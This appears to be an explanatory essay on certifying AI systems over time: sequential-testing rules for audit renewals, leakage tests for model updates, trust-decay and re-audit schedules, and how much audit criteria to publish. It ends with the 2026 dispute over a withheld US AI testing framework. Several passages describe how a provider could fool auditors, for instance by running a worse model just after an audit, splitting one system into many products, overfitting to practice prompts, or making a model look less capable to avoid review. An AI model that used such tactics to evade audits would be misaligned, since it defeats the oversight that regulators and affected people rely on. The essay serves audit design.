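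deVadoss proposes a penalty proportional to the squared differences between the declared and actual shares. Here these add up to 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. With a penalty weight of ten times the certificate's value, the false declaration costs 1.25 times that value and buys only a 63% chance of getting it. Small distortions can still pay, because halving the distortion roughly halves the gain but cuts the penalty to a quarter. In simulations of 500 declared mixes, the chance that an unfit system obtained a certificate was 0.457 without a penalty and 0.002 with a weight of ten. The regulator needs records of the actual traffic to calculate the penalty.

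A stated horizon could also simplify lawsuits. In US law, a company can be negligent just for breaking a safety regulation, without a debate about whether it acted reasonably. If a regulation required the certificate, an insurer could be negligent just for running its model past the horizon or after an alarm. deVadoss compares this with an aircraft's airworthiness certificate, which stays valid only while the aircraft is maintained according to the rules.

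### Renewal as repeated testing

Every renewal gives a bad model another chance to pass by luck. Suppose the insurer's model is borderline, with a true failure rate of exactly 5%, and the auditor accepts a 5% risk of error in each audit. If each audit uses fresh claims, the chance of at least one false certificate in ten audits is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

An auditor who repeats the same test allows the same chance of error each time. This limits the risk in each audit, but the probability of at least one error approaches 1 as the audits continue.

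The auditor can instead halve the level at each renewal, so audit j has level 0.05 · 2^(−j). These levels (0.025, 0.0125, 0.00625 and so on) never add up to more than 0.05, so the chance of ever issuing a false certificate is at most 5%, however many audits there are.

The price is that good models soon become unable to pass. With 100 challenges and no failures, the Clopper–Pearson bound is 1 − α^(1/100), which rises as the level α falls:

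| Audit | Level | Bound after 0 failures in 100 | Certificate at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 3.62% | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 4.29% | Yes |
| 3 | 0.00625 | 4.95% | Yes |
| 4 | 0.003125 | 5.61% | No |

From the fourth audit on, a model can't pass even with a perfect score on 100 claims. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would get a perfect score with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.0059, and the auditor no longer accepts a risk that large. The first three audits are also strict, because they allow no failures. A good model that fails on 2% of claims passes each one only 13% of the time.

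Larger samples solve part of the problem. Each halving adds about 14 to the number of claims a model must complete without a failure to earn a certificate, so the fourth audit needs 113 claims and the tenth needs 194. A model that fails on 2% of claims would rarely complete 194 without a failure, so the auditor needs an even larger sample that allows a few failures.

Alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine published in 2008, makes the error level depend on the provider's record. The auditor keeps a budget W for the insurer and tests each version at a level α no higher than W/(1 + W). If the version passes, the auditor adds up to 0.05 to the budget. If it fails, the auditor deducts α/(1 − α). For example, if the budget is 0.05 and the auditor tests at 0.02, the budget rises to at most 0.10 after a pass or falls to about 0.03 after a failure.

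This guarantees that the expected number of false certificates is at most 5% of the expected total number of certificates plus 0.95. A company that expects 20 certificates can expect at most about one of them to be false. If a company submits only bad versions, all its certificates are false, and their expected number x must satisfy x ≤ 0.05 · (x + 0.95), which gives x ≤ 0.05. So the company's chance of ever getting a certificate is at most 5%, compared with 40% after ten borderline audits if the auditor resets the level.

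deVadoss simulated the three rules over 24 audits of 400 claims each. On average, seven in ten versions were good, with a failure rate of 2%, and the others failed on exactly 5%.

| Rule | Runs with a false certificate | Good versions certified | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 5% | 23% | 94% | At most a 5% risk in each audit |
| Halving | 1% | 21% | At most a 5% risk of any false certificate |
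| Alpha-investing | 34% | 92% | False certificates are at most about 5% of the total, in expectation |

In this simulation, alpha-investing did slightly worse than resetting on both measures. Its guarantee is valuable when most versions are bad, and here most were not. A long run of passes can also make the tests too lenient. After ten passes in a row, a budget that started at 0.05 has grown to 0.55 and permits a level of 35%. The auditor could then accept 17 failures in 400 claims, instead of the 12 allowed at the usual 5% level. A regulator can cap the level at 5% without losing the guarantee.

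The choice of rule matters most for versions close to the threshold. When the bad versions failed on 8% of claims, none of the rules produced a false certificate in more than 0.1% of runs, but halving still certified only 21% of the good versions. Halving is therefore a poor default for an auditor who can test only 400 claims, but it makes sense where one false certificate could be disastrous and the auditor can keep increasing the sample size.

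A firm could get around any of these budgets by registering one system as ten products, each with a fresh budget. deVadoss proposes setting one error level for the whole firm, which the firm divides among its products as it likes. This requires the regulator to know which products belong to the same firm.

### Certifying what an update left alone

A full audit after every update is wasteful if the update affected only a few kinds of claims. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose a test for whether an update stayed within limits the developer declared in advance.

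Suppose the insurer wants to retrain its model on storm damage. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before training, the insurer writes down a rule that identifies storm claims and publishes a hash of it.
2. It trains the new model.
3. The auditor runs the old and new models on the same stream of fresh claims and ignores the storm claims.
4. The auditor counts how often the two models decide differently on the rest. Usama and Qadir call this rate leakage. The update earns a certificate if leakage is below a limit, such as 2%.

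The auditor only compares the two models, so no adjuster has to grade the decisions. Without the hash, the insurer could choose the rule after training and declare exactly the claims whose decisions had changed, which would make leakage zero. Declaring all claims would also give zero leakage, so the certificate must state what share of the traffic the declared region covers. The insurer also must not train on the claims the auditor will use, or it could preserve the old decisions on those claims alone.

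A limit on overall change would not work for an update that is meant to change some decisions. If storm claims are 10% of all claims and the update changes 30% of storm decisions as intended, 3% of all decisions change even if decisions on other claims stay the same. A 2% limit on overall change would therefore reject the update.

Auditors can't rely on an ordinary confidence bound if they want to watch the results come in and stop as soon as the evidence is good enough. In simulations by Usama and Qadir, an auditor recalculated a Clopper–Pearson bound after every five samples and stopped at the first favourable result. This procedure falsely certified 33% of updates whose leakage was exactly at the limit, although the nominal risk was 5%.

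A test that stays valid under constant checking works like a bet against the claim that leakage is at least 2%. In the simplest version, the auditor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1/0.98 each time the models agree. If they disagree, the stake drops to zero. If leakage is 2% or more, the bet is fair or unfavourable, so the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The auditor issues the certificate when the stake reaches 20, which takes 149 agreements in a row.

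No valid method can do much better than 149 samples at this limit and a 5% risk, but a single disagreement ruins this simple bet. Usama and Qadir therefore spread the stake over several bets, most of which survive some disagreements. This method needs 172 samples if the models never disagree. Their more general method needs 451, because it gives a valid upper bound on leakage at every moment and doesn't require a limit fixed in advance. Updates that leak need more samples. In simulations with a true leakage of 1%, the median was 1,070 samples for the first method and 2,340 for the second.

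### How far real updates spread

Usama and Qadir measured leakage on a pool of 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. They trained open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters for narrow purposes, such as answering medical questions or filing science and technology news under business. They also tried anchoring, which penalises the new model during training for departing from the old model's answers on a separate set of unlabelled questions. The table gives leakage for two models, trained with a common method that adds a small set of new weights:

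| Update | Qwen 7B, ordinary | Qwen 7B, anchored | Llama 8B, ordinary | Llama 8B, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 9.9% | 3.3% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Legal questions | 9.5% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| News filing rule | 21.8% | 1.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

None of the ordinary updates qualified for a certificate, even at a 5% limit. After the medical update to Qwen, only a third of the changed decisions were about medicine. Accuracy on other subjects rose by 1.1 percentage points, but 7.7% of decisions on those subjects switched between right and wrong. In the training data for the news update, "Business" was always option C, and the models partly learned to prefer the letter C in unrelated questions. Shuffling the options reduced Qwen's leakage from 21.8% to 7.9%.

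With strong enough anchoring, all six updates qualified for a 5% certificate after 200 to 1,750 samples. The news filing rule remained almost intact, but Qwen lost part of its small gain on medical questions.

A certificate of this kind limits how much damage an update can do outside its region, because each changed decision adds at most one failure. It doesn't establish that any change is good, since the storm decisions could all have become worse and an improvement elsewhere counts as leakage. Suppose the old model failed on at most 2.5% of claims. If storm claims are 10% of the total, 2% leakage on the other 90% adds at most 1.8 percentage points. If a fresh audit finds that the new model fails on at most 5% of storm claims, these add at most 0.5 points. The new model's overall failure rate is then at most 4.8%, so the auditor could renew a 5% certificate by grading new decisions on storm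 claims alone. The risks of error in the three bounds add up, so each bound has to be stricter than usual.

An average can hide a large change in one small area. One anchored update taught Qwen false facts about certain subjects. Its overall leakage was only 5.3%, but it changed about nine in ten answers about closely related subjects. Auditors should therefore test important groups of cases separately.

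The bounds for successive updates also add up, so a 5% limit per update guarantees nothing after twenty updates. Usama and Qadir measured total drift outside the declared regions over four successive updates, and found 19.0% for the ordinary Qwen model and 4.3% for the anchored one. They divide the risk of error differently from the halving rule, giving update t a level of 6α/(π²t²). These levels also add up to α but shrink much more slowly. If an auditor used them for renewals at a 5% threshold, the 24th audit would need 193 claims with no errors, compared with 383 under halving.

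The method works only for outputs that the auditor can compare as decisions. A language model's calculations vary slightly depending on which requests the computer processes together in a batch, and these differences accumulate in a long answer. Changing the batches without updating the model changed 0.7% of Qwen's multiple-choice answers and the substance of 21% of its chat responses. No update could qualify for a certificate for open-ended chat. The auditor also needs to run the old model, which may be impossible if the model is rented and the provider has retired it.

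*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) provides the guarantee before the update exists. The team calculates a region of weights within which every model meets a stated requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. If an update would take the weights outside this region, the developer moves them to a nearby point inside it. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method the developer uses. The team tested the method on image recognition, hate speech detection and adapting a model to new languages. However, a small region may leave the model little room to learn anything new.

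### Trust that decays with time

Some proposals reduce the value of an audit continuously, without waiting for an expiry date. Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, would let AI agents spend more money the better they score in tests of robustness. An agent's score R then shrinks with the time t since its last audit:

effective score = R · e^(−λt)

The decay rate λ largely determines the result. If an agent scores 0.90 and needs 0.80 to keep its spending limit, its score falls below 0.80 after 12 days at a decay rate of 0.01 per day, and after 118 days at 0.001 per day. Baxi gives no data for choosing between these rates. The paper also describes the decay as slow at first and faster later, but under its formula the score falls fastest at the start. At 0.01 per day, the score loses half its original value in the first 69 days and a quarter in the next 69.

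*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) uses the same formula to rate add-on packages for AI agents, with a default of 0.01 per day. The reason given is that open-source packages are more likely to contain unpatched security flaws after three to six months without maintenance. This is a reasonable argument for neglected software, but it doesn't show how fast a language model's behaviour changes.

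*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) calculates how long an audit stays valid by dividing the tolerated calibration error by an assumed constant maximum rate of drift. Calibration error is the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. For medical AI, with a tolerance of 0.02 and a drift of 0.01 per month, an audit would stay valid for two months, and continuous verification would take about 3,100 labelled cases a month. For financial trading, an audit would stay valid for 17 hours. The drift rates in both examples are assumed, and the paper cites no measurements for them.

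Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, also use an exponential decay curve, but they call it an illustration and warn that real decay is often sudden. They want auditors to measure the decay rate for each kind of evidence and set renewal dates accordingly, which none of these four papers has done.

The available measurements mostly show sudden jumps. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (2025) asked several models questions about the 2024 US election and found lasting shifts in their answers on three dates. One shift coincided with a new version of GPT-4o, and the other two had no clear cause. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) followed OpenAI's models on the same materials science task for 18 months. Most of the largest variation came from one change to the service in November 2024, which took effect within a day. *Log Probability Tracking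 of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored the probabilities that models assign to words. Its examples include one change to Grok 4 between July and October 2025, and three changes to a DeepSeek model hosted on Fireworks between June and December.

An exponential curve can describe such jumps if it stands for the probability that nothing has changed yet. If changes come at random at an average rate λ, this probability after a time t is e^(−λt). With an average of one change every six months, the probability is 37% after six months. With an average of three, it is 5%. A rate of 0.01 per day, or one change every 100 days, would fit the examples from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* fairly well, but those examples were deliberately chosen to show changes, and some changes hardly matter. Under this interpretation, the formula is also less useful where good records exist. If the insurer can prove its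 system is unchanged, an old result is still valid for the same mix of claims. After a change, the auditor needs a new test, however recent the last one was.

Baxi adds random re-audits that become more likely over time. At each time step, the probability of an audit is 1 − e^(−μd), where d is the time since the last audit and μ is higher for agents with more spending power. With daily steps and μ = 0.01, the probability is 1% on the first day, 2% on the second and 26% on the thirtieth. The cumulative probability of an audit passes 50% within 12 days and reaches 99% within 30. A regulator who takes μ = 0.01 to mean one audit every hundred days would therefore end up with about eight times as many audits as expected.

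A dishonest provider can also use the rising probability to work out when cheating is safest. If it switches to a worse model for the first three days after each audit, the chance of an audit in those days is about 6%. A constant probability of 8% per day would raise that chance to 22% with about the same number of audits overall. The rising schedule is better at preventing very long gaps between audits, but an auditor using a constant probability can also prevent them by setting a maximum gap.

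### Revocation and short lifetimes

An auditor can revoke a certificate that becomes wrong before its expiry date. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes certificates with an expiry date and a public log of revocations. Grounds for revocation would include a serious incident, inaccurate evidence, a change to the system beyond its approved scope, or a new legal threshold. Hospitals, insurers and regulators could check a certificate's status before relying on it. Saparning expects a system that drifts out of compliance to lose its authorisation automatically, but somebody would still have to measure the drift, because a log can't detect it.

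This proposal is modeled on the certificates that secure websites. A web certificate confirms that an encryption key belongs to a particular domain name. If a thief steals the key, the issuer can revoke the certificate, but revocation often fails. Many browsers have accepted a certificate when the server that lists revocations did not respond, and an attacker who controls the connection can block the response.

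The industry has therefore turned to shorter lifetimes. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, a body of certificate issuers and browser makers, voted to cut the maximum term in stages. It fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Expiry protects users even if nobody notices that a key has been stolen. If the theft happens at a random time and revocation fails, a certificate with a 398-day term remains usable for 199 days on average, and one with a 47-day term for about 24.

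The same argument applies to AI certificates, because developers make many changes to models without announcing them. But a 47-day term would be far harder to sustain. A web server can renew its certificate automatically within seconds, since the issuer only has to check that the applicant controls the domain. An AI audit needs fresh challenges and people to grade the answers, and a 47-day term would require about eight such audits a year.

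Frequent AI audits also create errors. Unlike a domain name check, which has a clear answer, an audit based on a sample can pass a bad model by luck. With eight audits a year at the 5% level, a borderline model has a 34% chance of getting at least one false certificate. If the auditor reuses hidden challenges, each renewal reveals a little more about them.

A browser checks the certificate on every connection and warns the user if it has expired. A policyholder whose claim the model has denied will probably never look at the auditor's log, so another party has to enforce the expiry date. deVadoss suggests those that can refuse service, such as cloud platforms, app stores, payment companies and the insurers that cover the provider's liability.

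An auditor can get much of the benefit of short lifetimes by frequently renewing only the part of the certificate that takes little work. The full audit might be valid for six months, provided the auditor signs a short statement every week confirming that the digest still matches and the monitor has raised no alarm. If the statement doesn't arrive, the certificate lapses and the fallback takes over, even if nobody has found a fault or published a revocation. An auditor that loses access to the system can't sign, so a provider can't keep its certificate by shutting the auditor out.

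## How much of the audit criteria to publish

Whatever the auditor publishes to help the regulator judge a certificate also reaches the insurer. The benefit and the danger differ for each kind of information:

| Information | What the public can do with it | What a provider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Property and threshold | Judge whether the standard is strict enough | Aim for the pass mark and stop there |
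| Method | Repeat the test or find faults in it | Exploit whatever the graders overlook |
| Individual challenges | Find wrong or unfair questions | Learn the answers |
| Date | Check that the audit took place on time | Use a better model that week |
| Results | Decide whether to rely on the system, and see whether the auditor ever fails anyone | Gradually learn about hidden challenges |

The auditor can safely publish more after the audit, when knowing its date no longer helps the insurer cheat. Knowing the challenges doesn't help either, provided the auditor never uses them again.

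The audit method is the hardest part to classify. An insurer can do little harm if it knows that adjusters will grade a random sample of ordinary claims. A detailed grading guide is more dangerous to publish. If graders must accept any denial letter that cites a relevant policy clause, an insurer that has read the guide can train its model to cite a clause in every letter and keep denying valid claims.

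### What people do when they know the test

Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a school could in theory choose its pupils by counting the books in their homes. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to show how publishing a rule can ruin it. Books are cheap, and parents who know the rule can buy many that nobody will read.

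In their model, the school publishes its rule first, and each applicant may then pay to change what the school sees. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant and rejection −1, so an applicant will pay anything less than 2 to be accepted instead of rejected. Suppose a book costs 0.04 on this scale, so a family will buy at most 49, and the school wants families that already own more than 100. If the school publishes a requirement of 101 books, every family that started with 52 or more will meet it.

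The school can correct for this without hiding anything by asking for 150 books. A family with 101 will buy the missing 49. A family with 100 would need 50, which would cost exactly 2, so it doesn't buy them. The school now admits exactly the families it wanted, although some of them have to buy 49 useless books.

This works only if the school knows what manipulation costs. If some families can get books at half price, they will buy up to 99, so those that started with only 51 will get in. Hardt and colleagues prove that for some kinds of cost, even finding an approximately optimal rule is computationally intractable. They give an efficient method for a broad class of simpler costs. They tested it on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

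Their model treats every change an applicant makes as a disguise. An insurer that learns the criterion may disguise its model's failings too, but it may also retrain the model so that it makes better decisions. The economist Edward Lazear examined this second response in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006). He asked when a school should tell pupils what will be in the exam, and when the police should tell drivers which roads they are watching.

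His reasoning carries over to the insurer. Suppose it handles ten kinds of claims, none of them well, and the auditor can afford to test only two kinds thoroughly. The insurer loses €500,000 for each tested kind that fails. If the auditor announces the two kinds, the insurer will fix those and ignore the other eight. If the auditor keeps the choice secret, each kind has a one in five chance of being in the test, so leaving it unfixed costs the insurer €100,000 on average. The result depends on the cost of fixing one kind:

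| Cost of fixing one kind | Kinds fixed if the auditor announces the choice | Kinds fixed if the choice is secret |
|---|---|---|
| €60,000 | 2 | 10 |
| €150,000 | 2 | 0 |

When improvement costs the insurer little, announcing the test leads it to work on only two kinds of claims instead of ten. When improvement costs a lot, secrecy makes a test of any one kind of claim so unlikely that the insurer prefers to risk failing. Lazear concludes that announcing the test is better when learning is difficult or monitoring is weak, and that secrecy is better otherwise.

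The auditor can also combine publication with secrecy. If each kind costs the insurer €150,000 to fix, the auditor could announce a shortlist of six and secretly test two of them. Each kind on the list then has a one in three chance of being tested, so neglecting it would cost the insurer about €167,000 on average, and the insurer fixes all six. With seven on the list, the average loss falls to about €143,000 and the insurer fixes none. If the penalty rose to €800,000 per failure, complete secrecy would be enough to make the insurer fix all ten.

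In every version of this example, the insurer knows what counts as a failure and the consequences of failing. The auditor hides only which kinds of claims it will test. Lazear's argument therefore supports keeping the choice of challenges secret, but gives no reason to hide the property or the threshold. An insurer that didn't know the standard could not fix anything with confidence.

### What secrecy costs

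Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because a rule may leak, and because outsiders can often work it out from past decisions. An auditor that hides its pass mark but publishes its results would soon reveal the mark. If one insurer passes with 10 failures and another is refused with 13, outsiders can infer that the limit is 10, 11 or 12.

A half-known rule can be worse than a published one. Keeping the school's book requirement secret works perfectly only if nobody suspects that books matter. Suppose the school secretly requires 150 books and parents, judging from last year's admissions, guess 130. Families with 81 to 129 books buy enough to reach 130, and families with 130 to 149 buy none. The school rejects them all, including every family that started with 101 to 149 books, whom it wanted. If the school secretly requires only 101 books, the same wrong guess lets in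 families that started with as few as 81.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme et al., 2021) compares a secret rule, which people must guess, with a published rule designed to withstand gaming, and calls the extra error under the secret rule the "price of opacity". A 2022 study by Wang and colleagues, cited in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026), found that publishing an algorithm can make its predictions more accurate even when gaming takes little effort. In an AI audit, secrecy hurts providers with sound systems, because a company that has to guess what the auditor counts as a failure may spend months on the wrong improvements.

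Cofone and Strandburg, who are law professors, argue that gaming is a much rarer danger than the people who invoke it suggest. They count as gaming only behaviour that wins someone an undeserved result, which excludes real improvement. By their analysis, a disclosure seriously increases the danger only under four conditions:

1. The metric is an imperfect stand-in for what the decision-maker really wants to know.
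2. The disclosure concerns something that the person under assessment can change.
3. Changing it costs less than the better result is worth.
4. The change improves the score without making the person any more deserving.

They have in mind people judged by algorithms, such as loan applicants, who can't change their age and may not be able to afford other changes. A company under audit can change almost anything about its model, and a certificate may be worth millions, so the second and third conditions will usually hold. Whether publication is safe then depends on the quality of the metric. If the metric is the share of wrong decisions on fresh, ordinary claims, the only honest way for the insurer to improve its score is to make fewer wrong decisions, so publication is safe. If the metric is the share of denial letters that cite a clause, publication invites gaming.

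An auditor could object to publishing detailed criteria because AI auditors often have no strong metric for the properties they care about most. For example, they may count how often a model refuses harmful requests because they can't directly measure how much harm it will do. A weak metric can be informative as long as nobody is trying to raise it. The number of books in a home, for instance, predicts a child's success until parents start buying books to improve their child's chances. Publishing a weak metric in detail may therefore make it uninformative.

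An auditor has good reason to withhold the details of a weak metric, but not to hide that it uses one. A relying party who is told only that a model is "safe" can't know that the auditor measured safety by counting refusals, and will rely on the certificate for more than it can support. The auditor can publish what it measured and how that differs from what people want to know, while keeping the exact prompts and finer details of the grading secret.

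Secrecy can also serve the people who set the test. Cofone and Strandburg treat designers of decision systems as agents of the public who may act in their own interest when unobserved. An official can use fears of gaming as an excuse to hide a careless or biased method. Cofone and Strandburg therefore don't want designers to decide alone what to disclose. Error rates, and how they vary between groups of people, reveal little that anyone could exploit, so designers can publish them first. If the disparities were large, designers would then have to disclose more unless they had a good explanation. For AI audits, the equivalent would be figures on how often an auditor passes systems that later fail, and whether those passes go disproportionately to particular companies.

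There is little evidence on how often publication leads to gaming. Veale (2017), in *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications*, interviewed 27 people, mostly public servants, who worked on machine learning projects in five countries. Many feared gaming, but most of those who did had not experienced it with a system in use. One tax agency published the areas in which it looked for fraud, such as a sector or size of business, but kept its model's weights secret. The British and Dutch prison systems published even the weights of their models for predicting reoffending. This shows only that some criteria are safe to publish, because such predictions rely heavily on criminal records, which prisoners can't change. The interviewees' lack of experience with gaming is also weak evidence that it is rare, because successful gaming is hard to notice.

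Another tax agency hid its risk indicators from its own auditors because it feared that they would investigate those indicators and stop looking for anything else. An AI auditor's graders could make the same mistake if they knew which kinds of claims the auditor already suspected.

### The lesson from computer security

Computer security has had this argument for longer. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the whole system. Only the key, which its users can easily replace, has to stay secret. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace how this became the accepted view in security and ask what people who work on AI can learn from it.

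Critics of secrecy concede that hiding the design of a well-built system can add some protection, because an attacker who doesn't know how the system works has more to do. But they object to relying on it. Secrecy doesn't remove a system's flaws, and designers who count on it tend to overestimate how safe they are and lose the help of outsiders who would have found those flaws.

The criteria in an audit are like the design of a cipher, and the challenges are like its key. If 400 claims leak, the auditor can draw another 400 from the archive, but it can't so easily replace a grading method that works only while it is secret. The auditor can therefore test its method by supposing that the insurer has read everything except the challenges. If the insurer could then pass with a bad model, the method needs repair, and keeping it secret will only delay the problem.

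The comparison with ciphers is weaker in two respects. A cipher's designers can often state precisely what it protects against, but nobody can define a harmless chatbot as precisely. Publishing the criteria also helps only if competent people read them. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who made this point about open-source software and added that the developers must then promptly fix any flaws found.

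Under coordinated disclosure, a security researcher who finds a flaw tells the developer privately, allows time for a repair and then informs the public. An auditor can similarly delay publishing its challenges.

### Public criteria with hidden questions

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, chose a compromise for AILuminate, the chatbot safety test it released in December 2024. Its published assessment standard describes twelve categories of hazard and what counts as an unsafe answer. MLCommons also wrote about 24,000 prompts, half for developers to practise on and half for the official test. Developers don't see the official prompts or the AI models that grade the official answers.

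The practice prompts let an honest developer find and correct weaknesses before the test. They can also help auditors detect a developer that has merely trained its model on them. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 1% of the practice prompts and 5% of the official ones. If the two sets are equally difficult and each contains 12,000 independent prompts, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about half a percentage point, so the model is almost certainly overfitted to the practice prompts.

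However, outsiders have to trust MLCommons, because they can't check whether the two sets are equally difficult, whether the official prompts contain errors, whether the graders judge the answers to those prompts correctly, or whether somebody has leaked the official set to a favoured company.

PeerBench, the examination system that Wohnig and colleagues propose, would eventually let outsiders check the questions as well. While a test is in use, reviewers see small random portions of it in a form hard to copy, such as images, and rerun the scoring. When the test is retired, PeerBench publishes the questions, the models' answers, the scores and the reviews. Anyone can then compare them with the commitment the test's contributor made in advance. A retired test never counts towards a later model's score.

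Wohnig and colleagues suggest two further safeguards for the period of secrecy: the organisers would publish summaries of each hidden test's topics and difficulty, and members of several institutions would take turns on the supervising board. The summaries would help a regulator notice, for example, that an insurance test contained no storm claims. But until the test is retired, the regulator has to trust that the summaries are accurate.

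A serious drawback of delayed publication is that readers may find errors too late to correct the certificate. By the time a reader finds that 30 of the 400 claims had wrong reference answers, the certificate may have expired, and the insurer may have decided thousands of claims under it. An auditor can reduce this risk by having a second expert examine the challenges before the audit, or by opening a verifiable random sample of them to the regulator.

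PeerBench also can't prevent a contributor from privately sending a test to a friend at an AI company. To discourage this, Wohnig and colleagues rely on comparisons between contributors' results and on deposits that cheaters would lose. PeerBench treats a new model's score as provisional until every test older than the model has been retired, in case the company kept the questions that its earlier models answered. Testing all models at the same moment and then discarding the questions would be fairer, but it would require a constant supply of new tests, and models tested at different times would be hard to compare.

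Poor questions can influence the scores while they are still secret. PeerBench gives a test a weight of 0.7 times its average review, on a scale from −1 to 2, plus up to 0.6 for the contributor's reputation. A test with an average review of −0.5 would still have a weight of 0.25 if its contributor had the highest possible reputation. The public would not learn what the reviewers disliked until the test was retired.

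These designs suggest a publication schedule for the insurer's audit. Before the audit, the auditor publishes the property, the threshold, the number of claims, how it will draw them and the graders' qualifications, along with a commitment to the claims. It keeps the exact date private. When it issues the certificate, it publishes the date and the result. After retiring the claims, it publishes them with personal details removed, along with the graders' verdicts. An auditor that plans to reuse the claims has to postpone that step and release less detailed results, and the public has to trust the auditor for longer.

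### The dispute over the US testing framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order required several agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It also required them to work with AI companies to design a voluntary framework in which a company can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected "trusted partners".

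The administration finished the framework by the beginning of August but did not publish it, although the order describes only the benchmarking process as classified. Asked about the framework, a White House official told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Sources quoted by Axios a day later said that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define "state of the art" (*Scoop*, 2026).

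Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies on 1 September. The administration refused to produce key documents despite an agreement the two sides reached that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports, from the government's letter of 30 October and the attached index, that the government found 30 records totalling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework, and withheld every page. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government was entitled to withhold them.

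#### The government's reasons

The government gave three grounds for withholding the framework: national security, a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, and the protection of confidential advice within the executive branch. It claimed commercial confidentiality only for 28 other records, which identify trusted partners and, it said, drew on companies' customer lists. The national security exemption applies to properly classified information, so the government's use of it is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless the framework contains some classified passages or was classified later.

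None of these grounds concerns gaming, although the government could make that argument. A company that wants to avoid a review has an incentive to make its model look less capable than it is, which would be easier if it knew the test tasks and the threshold. The framework is voluntary, so the company could also decline to take part, but refusing may be risky. Protect Democracy points out in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) that ten days after the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led the company to suspend two models worldwide.

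Even so, keeping the framework from the public does little to prevent gaming, because the companies most likely to be reviewed already know the rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and officials went through the final version with the companies they had invited. Those who don't know its contents are mostly smaller competitors and outsiders who could have criticised it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or what the thresholds were. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that companies the government has not briefed may stay out because they know too little about the framework.

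#### The critics' case

In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations asked the president to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The signatories included critics on the left, such as the Center for American Progress, and on the right, such as Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for security reasons, and warned that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' position.

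The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a hidden evaluation can't give people a reason to trust the models, which is its main purpose. Outsiders can't tell whether the government approved a model out of favouritism or blocked one out of a grudge. Cato would publish the definition of a covered model and the evaluation criteria, but keep secret whatever could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

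These positions are closer together than the lawsuit suggests:

| Information | What the public knew in autumn 2026 | What the critics want |
|---|---|---|
| Property and threshold | The general subject, advanced cyber capabilities, but no threshold | The definition of a covered model and the standards it must meet |
| Method | Almost nothing about the benchmarks, which are classified | The structure of the review and the criteria, without details useful to attackers |
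| Individual challenges | Nothing | No request for the test tasks |
| Date | A window of up to 30 days before release to partners | No request for the dates of individual reviews |
| Results | Only what companies chose to say | Cato objects that they remain secret |

The dispute is therefore mainly about the property, the threshold and the outline of the method, and the threshold is the most difficult of these. Axios reported that the threshold is classified too, but Protect Democracy says the order classifies only the benchmarking method. The order's wording allows either reading. A precise threshold might reveal to a hostile state which capabilities worry the NSA, the intelligence agency whose director decides which models are covered. A definition of "state of the art" would reveal much less, and a company needs one to know whether its next model may need a review.

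Protect Democracy also asks who takes part and what legal authority the government has. These questions go beyond audit criteria, but they affect how much an approval is worth. If an agency can decide which customers get a model first, a company has a reason to please that agency in ways unrelated to safety.

Results have become less public as well. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing unit in the Commerce Department, published its assessments of models until June 2026, when officials told it to stop while they carried out the order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Under the new framework, neither the government nor a company has to publish the outcome of a review or disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive,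 Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive", but customers can't tell from this whether the reviewers found anything wrong.

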